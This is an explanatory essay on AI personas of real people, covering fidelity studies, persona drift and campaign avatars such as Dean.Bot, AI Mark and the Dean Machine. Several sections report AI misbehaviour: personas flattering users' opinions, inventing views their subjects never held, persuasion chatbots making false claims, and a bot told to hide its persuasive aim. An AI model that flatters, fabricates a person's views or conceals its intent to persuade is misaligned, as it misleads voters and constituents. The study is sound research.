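DigiDan, a model built to write like Daniel Dennett, was an early test case. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) made it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without selecting the best ones. They then asked 425 people to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

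The 25 experts on Dennett's work correctly picked his answer over the machine's 51 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to be right about 80 per cent of the time. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

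This was impressive for GPT-3, which is primitive by current standards. But the experts were judging who wrote each answer, which depends on both style and content, so a machine answer could fool them and still defend a position Dennett would have rejected. He had also published an unusual amount, much of it on the kind of question the researchers asked, and few people who commission a persona can supply anything comparable.

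### What the 85 per cent is a percentage of

The best-known figure for how well AI personas predict people's views comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke for about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans about their life stories and opinions on current issues. The researchers put each person's whole transcript, 6,491 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The model then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

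The personas chose the same answer as the person 68.85 per cent of the time, while the participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which means the personas matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as people matched their own. It's reasonable to allow for people changing their minds or ticking the wrong box, but nearly a third of the personas' answers were wrong, so the figure doesn't mean that 85 per cent were right.

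A later version of the paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, repeats the exercise with Claude Opus 5.5. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time. The model scored 60.4 per cent with only basic demographic facts, 69.4 per cent with the interview, and 72.8 per cent with the interview and the person's answers to other surveys. The participants' own consistency was 79.5 per cent in this version. The best prompted personas therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching participants as well as they matched themselves. A smaller model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on participants' responses scored 75.2 per cent.

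Personas did much worse at predicting what people do. The participants also played five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. None of the prompted personas predicted their choices better than guessing the average choice for everyone, and the interviews didn't help. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. Similarly, a candidate's avatar might report her principles fairly well but predict poorly how she would vote on a tight budget.

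### Matching a population and missing the person

Suppose that each of ten councillors has a persona. Six of the councillors want to keep the local clinic and four want to close it. A newspaper polls the personas and gets the correct totals, six for keeping it and four for closing it. But the four personas that favour closure might all belong to councillors who want to keep the clinic, while the four councillors who want to close it all have personas that favour keeping it. Eight of the ten personas would then misrepresent their councillors, and nobody could tell from the totals.

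A less striking failure is probably more common, such as an avatar that always gives the party line. If all ten personas answer "keep", six are right, even though none of them contains any information about a particular councillor.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found something similar. They ran 19 studies, whose plans they had publicly registered in advance, and measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. The researchers put those answers into a model's prompt, using GPT-4.1 in most tests, and compared each persona's answers in the studies with the person's own.

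On an accuracy scale that gives partial credit for near misses, personas based on hundreds of a person's answers scored 0.748. Personas based on only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, the model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The extra answers added almost nothing to accuracy, but they improved correlation more. Correlation measures whether the personas of people who scored high on a question also scored high (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It averaged 0.20, against 0.145 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues compare 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence.

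They give an example of how correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Fuller personas might answer 3 and 5, which is just as far off but puts the two people in the right order. That could be enough for a market researcher who wants to know which customers are more anxious, but it doesn't help someone whose persona overstates her anxiety to her employer.

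Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The personas' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to the real people's, and they varied less than the people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes (insufficient individuation). The answers were closer still to those of demographic personas (stereotyping). The personas were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics (representation bias). They leaned towards certain opinions, for instance accepting hiring algorithms more readily than the people they represented (ideological bias). They also knew too much and reasoned too well, often answering factual questions perfectly when the people had not (hyper-rationality).

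Political candidates are difficult subjects because correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer looked more respectable than another. The persona of a politician who has unusual views and says unpopular things is therefore among the most likely to drift towards what a sensible-sounding stranger would say.

Park and colleagues tested these distortions in the later version of their paper and found that better information can reverse some of them. The demographic personas agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the real person only 61 per cent. Personas given the interview and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the real person 73 per cent, but they were no less hyper-rational.

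The two groups used different models and different kinds of personal information, which may explain part of the disagreement. A newer model alone is unlikely to explain all of it, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation under any set-up was 0.232. The questions also differed. The General Social Survey is old and famous, so training data probably includes much writing about how various kinds of people answer it, whereas many of Peng and colleagues' questions were new. People who talk to a persona ask about this year's budget or their own job, so the weaker results are probably the better guide to how personas perform in use.

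### Convincing people who know the person

Questionnaires also leave out conversation. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) distinguishes fidelity to a particular person from general human-likeness, which a well-written fictional character can also have. Brunet argues that a test of fidelity, in its strongest form, needs a judge who knows the person, and that a stranger, a colleague and a spouse will give different results.

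*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models without such judges. In one part of the benchmark, a model read some of a Chinese microblogger's earlier posts and then chose which of four real replies to a new post was theirs. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 53.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5 46.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Both models are now outdated, so current ones would presumably do better. Claude Sonnet 4's average over the whole benchmark was higher, at 76.2 per cent, partly because it scored 90.2 per cent on characters from eight classic novels, which it may well have read in training. It scored 84.4 per cent on Telegram messages, but Du and colleagues report using GPT-5 to write wrong options for that part, so a model could sometimes have found the right answer by spotting the one a human wrote.

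Three human annotators answered 50 of the microblog questions and averaged 64 per cent, compared with 60 for GPT-5. The annotators didn't know the microbloggers either, so GPT-5 was nearly as good as a stranger who had read the same posts. TwinVoice also measures several skills separately, and models were best at reproducing vocabulary and keeping opinions consistent, and worst at tone and at recalling facts about the person.

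*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well friends and strangers could tell a person's real replies from those of AI personas. The researchers used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build five personas in different ways. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the personas' replies and the volunteer's real reply by how likely each was to be genuine. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile of the volunteer. The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any persona's, while the strangers favored one persona's replies over the real ones by a wide margin.

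One question was whether the volunteer was more drawn to big cities or to the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer picked big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. A persona with fine-tuning alone replied, "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal!" The reply sounds like a friendly person texting, but it contains no opinion. Personas that could also search the old messages did better on questions like this. Guo and colleagues studied one volunteer and used a small model with seven billion parameters, so the absolute results may not last. The finding that strangers are easier to fool seems likely to last, since a stranger can judge only whether a reply is plausible, and most of a candidate's or celebrity's audience is in that position.

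Wellyanto and colleagues tested the copy of their lead author in a live chat experiment they call the Personal Imitation Game (November 2026). An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two anonymous players who both claim to be the same acquaintance, then chooses the real one. The players have to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogator can't simply ask personal questions, such as what they got for their birthday.

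The judges were 20 of the author's friends, who didn't know that an AI was involved. When the persona played against another friend who was also imitating the author, the judge chose the persona in 7 of 10 rounds. When it played against the author himself, the judge chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from a coin toss, so they don't show that the persona imitates the author better than his friends do, or that its imitation is imperfect. If the judges had guessed, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur about 34 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about 26 per cent.

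Brunet measures a judge's advantage by doubling the proportion of correct choices, subtracting one and ignoring any minus sign, so guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. Twenty rounds give only a rough estimate of this advantage. A result of 13 out of 20 gives an advantage of 0.30, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from 43 to 82 per cent, which is compatible with any advantage from 0 to 0.64.

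The game is also hard for humans. In 30 rounds with no AI, interrogators picked the right person only 17 times, although everyone in each group knew each other well. So a persona that passes this ten-minute test doesn't necessarily reproduce much of the person. In the rounds against his copy, the author was also answering two chats at once, which may have made him less convincing.

The follow-up interviews are more informative than the scores. Friends noticed that the persona used too many emojis and repeated the same greeting. It wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, which the author tends to save for the end. One interrogator called the persona incompetent, got no reaction, and said the author would have pushed back. The persona also ignored a mention of New Orleans, whereas the author himself brought up the trip he and a friend had taken there for a bachelor party. Wellyanto and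 colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have caused some of this by telling the model to stay on topic.

This study measures almost entirely whether a persona sounds like someone. In the all-human rounds, people mostly judged identity by word choice, typing habits and broad personality, and rarely mentioned values or preferences. A persona can also reproduce someone's views without sounding like them. When Park and colleagues reduced each interview to bullet points, which removed the person's way of speaking, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. Since people judge mostly by how a persona sounds, making it sound more like the person may make them more confident in answers that are no more accurate.

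### Long conversations and agreeable personas

An AI persona may become less faithful to the person it represents as a conversation goes on. Its instructions usually come at the beginning of the prompt, and they make up a shrinking share of the text the model processes as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. In others, models gradually returned to their default way of responding. A persona that drifts this way still uses the person's name but increasingly responds like a polite general-purpose assistant.

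The change can also be abrupt. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines what happens when a persona's description loses its privileged place at the top of the prompt but remains visible in the conversation. The model can still represent the character but stop speaking as it. If a software fault caused this in a candidate's avatar, voters would read an assistant's opinions under her photograph.

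Most measurements concern the assistant's default character, so they are only indirect evidence about copies of real people. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long programming sessions and found that drift wasn't limited to one company's models. Condensing the earlier conversation, which programs do to save space, didn't reliably undo the drift, but a single reminder largely did. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) simulated 100 conversations on each of several kinds of topic. The model stayed close to its usual character when helping with code or writing, and moved furthest from it when discussing emotional problems and the nature of AI. If personas of real people behave similarly, they will be least stable when someone is confiding in them.

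*AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the present subject because it uses digital twins of individual users. For most of the models tested, regularly refreshing a summary of the person kept the twins closer to their profiles over 100 turns than one fixed prompt did. The profiles consist mainly of background facts and traits such as extraversion and loneliness, so a twin could stay extraverted for 100 turns and still change its position on the clinic halfway through.

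Personas may also shift towards the opinions of whoever is talking to them. Language models do this even without a persona, and researchers call it sycophancy. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 openly available models various personalities and found that agreeable personas tended to endorse users' opinions more. The effect varied a lot between models, and some were less sycophantic with an explicit persona than with a generic prompt. All 13 were fairly small, with at most 20 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may be different in the models that most vendors use.

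The finding is still awkward for sponsors, because nearly everyone wants their persona to be warm. A campaign that describes its candidate as friendly and a good listener may unintentionally get an avatar that sympathises with closing a clinic when a taxpayer complains about costs, and with saving it when a patient's son writes in. The lack of pushback that Wellyanto and colleagues' interrogators noticed could be another symptom of the same problem. Before launch, a campaign can easily check for this by asking its avatar the same questions several times, each time as a voter with a different declared opinion, and seeing whether the candidate's position changes. It should run this check late in long conversations as well as at the start.

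### Why a doubting listener can't tell what went wrong

Suppose an executive's persona tells an employee that he thinks her department should merge with another, and this surprises her. Andersson and Elmqvist describe three possible explanations. In a schema gap, the persona contains a poor model of the executive, perhaps because it gave too much weight to a stray remark. In an epistemic gap, he really holds this view but she has never heard it. In a model artefact, the language model made the view up, drifted out of character or agreed with something she said earlier. She can't tell from the statement alone which explanation is correct.

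People learn when not to trust most tools by seeing them fail. A driver, for example, notices when her satnav takes her to the wrong place. The employee can't learn this way, because she would recognise a mistake only if she already knew what the executive thinks, which is what she was asking the persona. If she believes a wrong answer, she also starts to judge later answers against it. Andersson and Elmqvist conclude that the conditions under which such an agent fails are "structurally unlearnable".

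Park et al. and Peng et al. learned a good deal about when personas of living people fail by asking the people themselves. A persona's sponsor could do the same every few months and publish how often the persona was right on each kind of question. An employee consulting the persona would still know only that, say, one in four of its answers about company strategy is wrong, not whether a particular answer is. If the person has died, nobody can test the persona on questions the person never answered.

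People may also hesitate to use the obvious remedy of asking the executive. Andersson and Elmqvist point out that doubting a colleague's persona can feel like doubting the colleague. They suggest giving people an easy way to refer unresolved questions to the real person, which would also show the sponsor which answers people find hard to believe.

### Marking what is quoted and what is inferred

Andersson and Elmqvist mainly propose that a persona show which parts of an answer the person wrote and which the model inferred, with a link to the source where there is one. The employee could then see that the remark about merging departments comes from a planning document from last March, and read that document. This helps most with the schema gap, because she can compare the persona's version with something the executive produced. It also helps with inventions, provided that ordinary software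 checks the quoted words against the archive, because a model that makes up an opinion can also make up a citation for it.

However, quotation will cover only a small part of what people ask. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviewees had directly answered about one survey question in ten during the interviews and had given some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For the remaining half, the model had to rely mostly on general information about people. A persona of a candidate with ten years of speeches would have more to draw on for her favourite subjects, but if it labelled its answers honestly, it would still have to mark many of them as guesses. An "inferred" label should therefore distinguish a conclusion drawn from her voting record from one based on nothing she has said or done.

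An accurate quotation can also mislead. It may be years old, or come from a speech to an audience she was trying to please, so the label needs a date and some context. The sponsor may have chosen which documents went into the archive. Instructions also complicate labeling because they are neither quotation nor inference. If the campaign manager's order to reassure voters shapes the avatar's reply about the clinic, a fair label would have to identify that part as the campaign's message. A label can itself reveal a secret, because a voter who reads "Inferred from a private memo" learns that the memo exists and can probably guess what position it takes.

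A spoken persona can't link to its sources, but it could say "I" only when quoting the person, as Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest for survivors, and use the third person for inferences. For example, it might say, "I said in March that the clinic was under review. She would probably want to see the travel times before deciding." The switch sounds slightly odd, and many sponsors will dislike it, but it comes when listeners should become more careful.

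It is uncertain whether labelling a persona's answers would make listeners more careful. Andersson and Elmqvist cite research in which people tended to accept AI recommendations uncritically even when the system gave explanations and confidence scores, and they haven't yet tested their own proposal. An experiment would be fairly easy with a living person willing to answer the same questions as the persona. Half the listeners would see labelled answers and half plain ones. The labels would be useful if the first group believed fewer of the wrong answers without also believing fewer of the right ones.

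## Candidate avatars and whether disclosure is enough for voters

Campaigns already use a notice telling voters that they are talking to an AI, which is simpler than a label that separates quotation from inference. Researchers have tested the notice's effect. It costs little, and a regulator can check it quickly. If campaigns owed voters nothing more, several of the best-known candidate avatars would easily meet the standard.

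### Dean.Bot and the candidate's permission

In January 2024, visitors to the website Dean.Bot could talk to an AI that sounded like Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. A notice on the site, quoted in Spectrum News NY1's *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024), told visitors that this was an AI voice bot and "a fun educational tool", and that it might say things that were wrong or "shouldn't be said".

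This disclosure was fairly good, but the bot still went offline after OpenAI, whose technology it used, suspended the account of its developer, Delphi. OpenAI accused Delphi of knowingly violating policies that "disallow political campaigning, or impersonating an individual without consent". Neither ground depends on whether voters knew they were talking to software. Delphi apologised, said it had thought a supportive committee could commission a clone of a candidate, and barred political organisations from its platform.

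The sponsor was We Deserve Better, a super PAC, or political committee that can spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate with the candidate. *OpenAI Bans Custom GPT Dean.bot for Violating Political Generative AI Chatbot Rules* (2024) points out that either the committee had built the bot without Phillips' permission, or he may have broken campaign finance rules by working with it. A super PAC can therefore hardly run a persona that an American candidate has approved. The notice said that "we" had made the bot, and a visitor could easily have taken "we" to mean the Phillips campaign.

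After The Washington Post asked about OpenAI's rules, one of the committee's founders asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology. The bot stayed online until Delphi disabled it in response to OpenAI's suspension. A model maker's ban binds only its own customers, so a more determined sponsor could have moved the bot to another model.

OpenAI listed "chatbots impersonating candidates" among the abuses it expected in the 2024 elections. Its current rules focus on advocacy and scale. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* still allows campaigns to use OpenAI's products for "human-directed" tasks such as internal briefings and translation. An avatar that urges thousands of voters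 to support its candidate seems to break these rules even if she approved it and every voter saw a label.

### AI Yoon's borrowed wit

AI Yoon was a video avatar of Yoon Suk-yeol, the conservative candidate in South Korea's 2022 presidential election. It answered questions that voters sent in, using Yoon's face and voice. Yoon agreed to the avatar and recorded about 20 hours of audio and video for the company that built it, whereas Dean.Bot probably lacked its candidate's permission. South Korea's election commission allowed such avatars as long as campaigns identified them as synthetic.

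Yoon's staff wrote the avatar's answers and could read every line before release, so it could not invent a policy. They made it much livelier than Yoon, a former chief prosecutor with a rather stiff manner, hoping to appeal to younger voters. When asked whom it would save if the sitting president and Yoon's main rival were both drowning, for example, the avatar wished them both luck.

A notice that an avatar's face is synthetic doesn't tell voters that someone else wrote its witty answers. Politicians have long used speechwriters, but a candidate still has to deliver the speech and then take questions without them, and voters learn something about his temperament from how he handles those questions. An avatar's answers look like the same kind of evidence, but in this case the candidate's staff wrote them, so they were evidence about the staff. Temperament is a reasonable thing to vote on,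 so this is more serious than an idealised avatar of a singer, which misleads her fans about little that matters. The campaign could have fixed this by also disclosing that its staff had written the answers.

Voters may even prefer the improved version of a candidate. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* reports that people rated AI imitations of speakers on the BBC's *Question Time* higher than what the speakers had really said. The raters didn't know at first that AI had written some of the contributions. If people judge an imitation more authentic than the original, they are unlikely to notice on their own that an avatar flatters its candidate.

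### AI Mark, the chatbot of a sitting MP

AI Mark, an AI persona of the British Labour MP Mark Sewards, went online in August 2025. It used a language model to write answers to questions about policy and casework (constituents' individual problems) while his office was closed. In *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology*, Sewards explains that he agreed to it partly to support Neural Voice, a start-up in his Leeds constituency. The company gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini his speeches, stances and usual answers to casework questions, and cloned his voice from about two hours of recordings.

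PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP* describes an hour-long conversation with the AI version of Sewards on launch day. When asked about past Labour governments, it replied that the Iraq war had divided the party and damaged public trust. Sewards himself had never spoken publicly about Iraq. It also chose a drag name for him and wrote him a dating profile, although he has a wife and children.

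The Iraq answer was a more serious mistake than the dating profile, though the profile was what people laughed at. Nobody would take the profile for Sewards' own work, but a constituent who heard a sensible-sounding opinion about Iraq in her MP's voice would probably take it for his, even if she knew that software was speaking. Sewards told PoliticsHome that the model had drawn on his policy positions and other material he had given it, so the answer was at best an inference.

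AI Mark also refused to write a speech for Parliament, rank the parties, insult other politicians or name a favourite former prime minister. It often declined to give Sewards' personal opinion, saying it was only an AI model. Sewards recalls that journalists were disappointed when it wouldn't comment on opposition politicians or his own party's prime minister. On the banning of the protest group Palestine Action, it supported peaceful action and acknowledged that laws are needed to keep order, which would fit almost any position on the ban.

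Sewards found that he couldn't make AI Mark both safe and useful to talk to. Looser limits made its answers more interesting but also made it easier for strangers to get it to produce dating profiles. After thousands of conversations, he tightened the limits until it responded only to key phrases. Constituents had used it to ask about potholes, street lighting and housing, and an ordinary chatbot could answer most such questions without using his voice. He read every transcript to avoid missing a constituent's question, and he reports that the project saved no time.

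### Text bots and the Dean Machine

American campaigns used language models on a much larger scale before the 2026 midterms. In July, NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reported that several companies were training bots to sound like candidates in text messages. One of them, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million messages that year and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, some lasting hours. A person almost always writes the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies.

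Candidates seem uneasy about these bots. Ace Parsi, the West Virginia Democrat whose campaign used them, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and that using them was probably his campaign's most complicated decision. Vendors told NPR that many of their clients don't want publicity, partly because nobody knows how the public will react. A campaign that doesn't want to discuss its bot with reporters has a reason to make its notice to voters as inconspicuous as the law allows.

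Clark Dean, a businessman in Georgia's Republican primary for governor, did the opposite. The Clark Dean campaign's *Georgia Gubernatorial Candidate Clark Dean Launches “Dean Machine”* (2026) announced a chatbot named after his high-school nickname and promised voters clear disclosure and "not talking points, not spin". In its greeting, below Clark Dean for Governor's *Their Voice, Your Vote* on the campaign's website, the chatbot introduces itself as an AI persona, adds "I'm not Clark", and asks people to vote for him. This tells voters more than most labels do, because it identifies the software, the sponsor and roughly what the sponsor wants.

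The chatbot's answers were the problem. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns’ fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026), Greg Bluestein reports that when someone mentioned Dean's low poll numbers and told the chatbot to be honest about his chances, it replied, "If I lose having made that case honestly, I can live with that," and added that he couldn't have lived with not trying.

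In the greeting, "I" refers to a program that isn't Clark Dean, but in this reply it refers to Dean, since the program isn't running for governor. The reply therefore amounts to a claim that Dean has considered losing and made his peace with it. Perhaps he has, but a language model would write this sort of line for almost any candidate who was behind. The label at the top of the page doesn't help voters decide whether he ever said it.

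### Experiments on chatbots that argue for candidates

Election results are poor evidence of what these avatars do to voters, because too much else differed between the races to tell what the AI contributed. Yoon won by less than one percentage point. *Synthetic political actors*, a survey of AI-centred candidacies, records that a Japanese candidacy it lists as AI Anno came fifth of 56 in Tokyo's 2024 race for governor, with 154,638 votes, and that AI Steve, a British candidacy, came last in its race, with 179.

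Two sets of experiments published in December 2025 give better evidence about persuasion. In the first, in *Nature*, David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had people exchange messages with a chatbot that argued for one candidate in a real election. The American sample was 2,306 people, who rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris before and after the chat, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

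In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) write that about a third of the chatbots' effect on voters remained a month later. The chatbots were most persuasive when they discussed policy and gave specific evidence, and much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. But some of their factual claims were false. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told them to stick to the facts.

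The second set, in *Science*, examined why chatbots persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The most effective of eight prompts, an instruction to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

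The facts-and-evidence prompt also made the models less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, checkers rated 62 per cent of claims as accurate under that prompt, compared with 78 per cent under the others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that if a sponsor combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training, the chatbot would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They estimated that 29.7 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across all the chatbots they tested.

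False claims don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't reliably more persuasive. According to Rand, in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, a chatbot that has to keep producing claims eventually runs out of true ones. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods unintentionally by telling its avatar to back everything up with evidence. Restricting the avatar to a list of facts staff have checked should help, although it might then persuade fewer people.

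None of these chatbots spoke as a candidate. They argued for Harris or Trump in the third person, as a volunteer might, and Hackenburg and colleagues removed issue topics that referred to individual people. The results therefore can't show whether a chatbot speaking as the candidate ("I will protect your clinic") persuades more than an anonymous one ("she will protect your clinic"). It might, because the candidate seems to be making a commitment, or it might put people off. The experiments also can't show how accurately a campaign's chatbot would describe its candidate, because that would depend on the material the campaign supplies.

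Real voters can also ignore a campaign's messages. Deseret News (2026) reports that a Democrat-aligned committee hired the company Convos to text more than a million people in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race. More than 10,000 conversations followed, or roughly one for every hundred people texted. The committee's candidate, Chris Taylor, won by a large margin, so she would probably have won without those conversations.

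### What a label changes

The AI in the *Nature* experiments persuaded participants even though they knew that it was an AI and that it would try to persuade them. The experiments don't show whether telling them this made a difference, because every participant was told.

In July 2026, the week before the EU's disclosure rules took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared three levels of disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). They had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and read the bot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade them.

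Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label, and only 6.3 points with the instructions on display. Nearly 98 per cent of those who saw the plain label remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information, since at least 98 per cent of every group, including the one without a label, correctly said they had been talking to an AI.

This is strong evidence against relying on an AI notice to protect people from persuasion, but not a reason to drop the notice. People in a survey with an obvious chatbot don't need it, but a voter who gets a friendly text signed with a candidate's first name or hears a cloned voice on the phone may need it badly.

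The experiment can't show which part of the longer disclosure made people harder to persuade, since the third group learned the bot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide that aim all at once. The instruction to hide the aim may account for most of the effect, because people dislike finding out that someone meant to trick them. Participants who saw the instructions may also have been no better informed. They may have discounted true claims as well as false ones, and the experiment measured their attitudes to the policy but didn't test their knowledge of it.

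*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings that people read before a persuasive chat. In one study, the warning also explained the chatbot's motives. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that making people suspicious of a chatbot's politics also slightly reduced their trust in AI chatbots in general.

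Candidates have reason to fear the fuller disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who read the instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stiffer penalties for it. An earlier experiment, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. They thought less of organisations that used AI rather than people, and of those that tried to persuade rather than inform. However, a co-founder of Convos claims in Campaigns and Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some voters have longer conversations when they know from the start that they're texting an AI. He calls this anecdotal, and he sells the product. If fuller disclosure loses votes, campaigns that volunteer it will be at a disadvantage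 against those that don't, which is a good argument for making it compulsory.

In the clinic example, if the label read "AI avatar of the candidate," the voter would learn almost nothing he hadn't already guessed. If it instead read "The campaign has told this avatar to reassure voters," he would know how to take a warm remark about the clinic. The manager would also write a different instruction if she knew that voters would read it.

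### What American states require

American law mostly requires only the first of those labels. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey was considering requiring disclosure when a campaign uses generative AI to give voters election information. By Deseret News' count in May 2026, 29 states had banned political deepfakes or required campaigns to label them, but those laws cover images, video and voices, which a text bot doesn't use. There was no federal rule. Georgia's legislators, worried about free speech, declined to pass a general law on AI in campaigns, so the Dean Machine's disclosures went further than its home state's campaign law required.

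A rule requiring disclosure in the first message doesn't fit well with how the companies work. If a volunteer writes the opening text and software answers the reply, a notice in the opening text comes before the software is involved, and the voter may have forgotten it by the time he answers two days later. The notice would be more useful when the software takes over, and again if he returns to the conversation weeks later. Convos encourages people to return by letting them text the same number with questions for the rest of the campaign.

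None of these rules requires a campaign to reveal what it has told the bot to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data to choose their audience, though it doesn't cover chatbots. They add that a sponsor could describe its aims misleadingly, so an outsider would need the power to check the description against the actual prompt.

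### Delegates, trustees and the people an MP already represents

Dean wanted Georgians' votes, whereas Sewards already held office and represented the people who talked to his chatbot. Political theorists have long argued about whether someone in his position should act as a delegate, who does what constituents want, or as a trustee, who does what he judges best for them even if they disagree. Edmund Burke, who is usually cited for the trustee view, told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgment as well as his industry.

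Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), argued that neither account is enough by itself. Someone who mechanically carries out orders is closer to a tool than a representative, and someone who regularly ignores what people want isn't recognisably representing them. For Pitkin, representing people means acting in their interest and being responsive to them. A representative may go against their wishes, but then owes them a good explanation.

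A persona could do part of a delegate's work by collecting what constituents want and passing it on, as AI Mark did when it sent recordings of its conversations to Sewards' office. It can't do a trustee's work, because that consists of exercising judgment, and a persona can only predict what the politician would decide. It can repeat an explanation the politician has already given, but if he hasn't given one, an explanation made up by the model hides the fact that he still owes constituents his own.

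A sitting representative owes her constituents more than a candidate owes voters. A voter who dislikes a candidate's answers can vote for someone else, but constituents can't vote their MP out until the next election, and she acts even for those who voted against her. The comparison with a lawyer or press secretary also fails for an MP. A lawyer's duty to people other than her client is mainly not to deceive them, but constituents are the people an MP is supposed to work for.

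Suppose the candidate in the clinic example wins, and her avatar speaks as the mayor. The guarded answer that was acceptable during the campaign is no longer enough for the patient's son. He should be able to find out when she will decide, what evidence she is considering, and how to object before then. If she closes the clinic, she should give him her reasons herself. Her avatar shouldn't praise her record while helping him with a housing application, because he came to the mayor's office for help, not to her campaign.

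### Who answers for a promise the bot invents

A bot that speaks as a candidate will sooner or later promise something she never approved. If her campaign runs the bot, she has to answer for the promise, at least politically. But a committee, We Deserve Better, ran Dean.Bot, which imitated Dean Phillips. If Phillips had no part in it, he did nothing to give it apparent authority, and its promises weren't his. The committee should have answered for them, but voters can't vote a committee out. The practical remedy is for the candidate to disown the bot publicly as soon as she learns of it. Phillips' campaign didn't reply when Spectrum News asked about Dean.Bot.

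Dean.Bot's warning that it might say something wrong isn't enough either. It gives a voter some reason to doubt every answer but doesn't identify the wrong ones. A campaign that knows its bot makes mistakes is better placed than the voter to find them.

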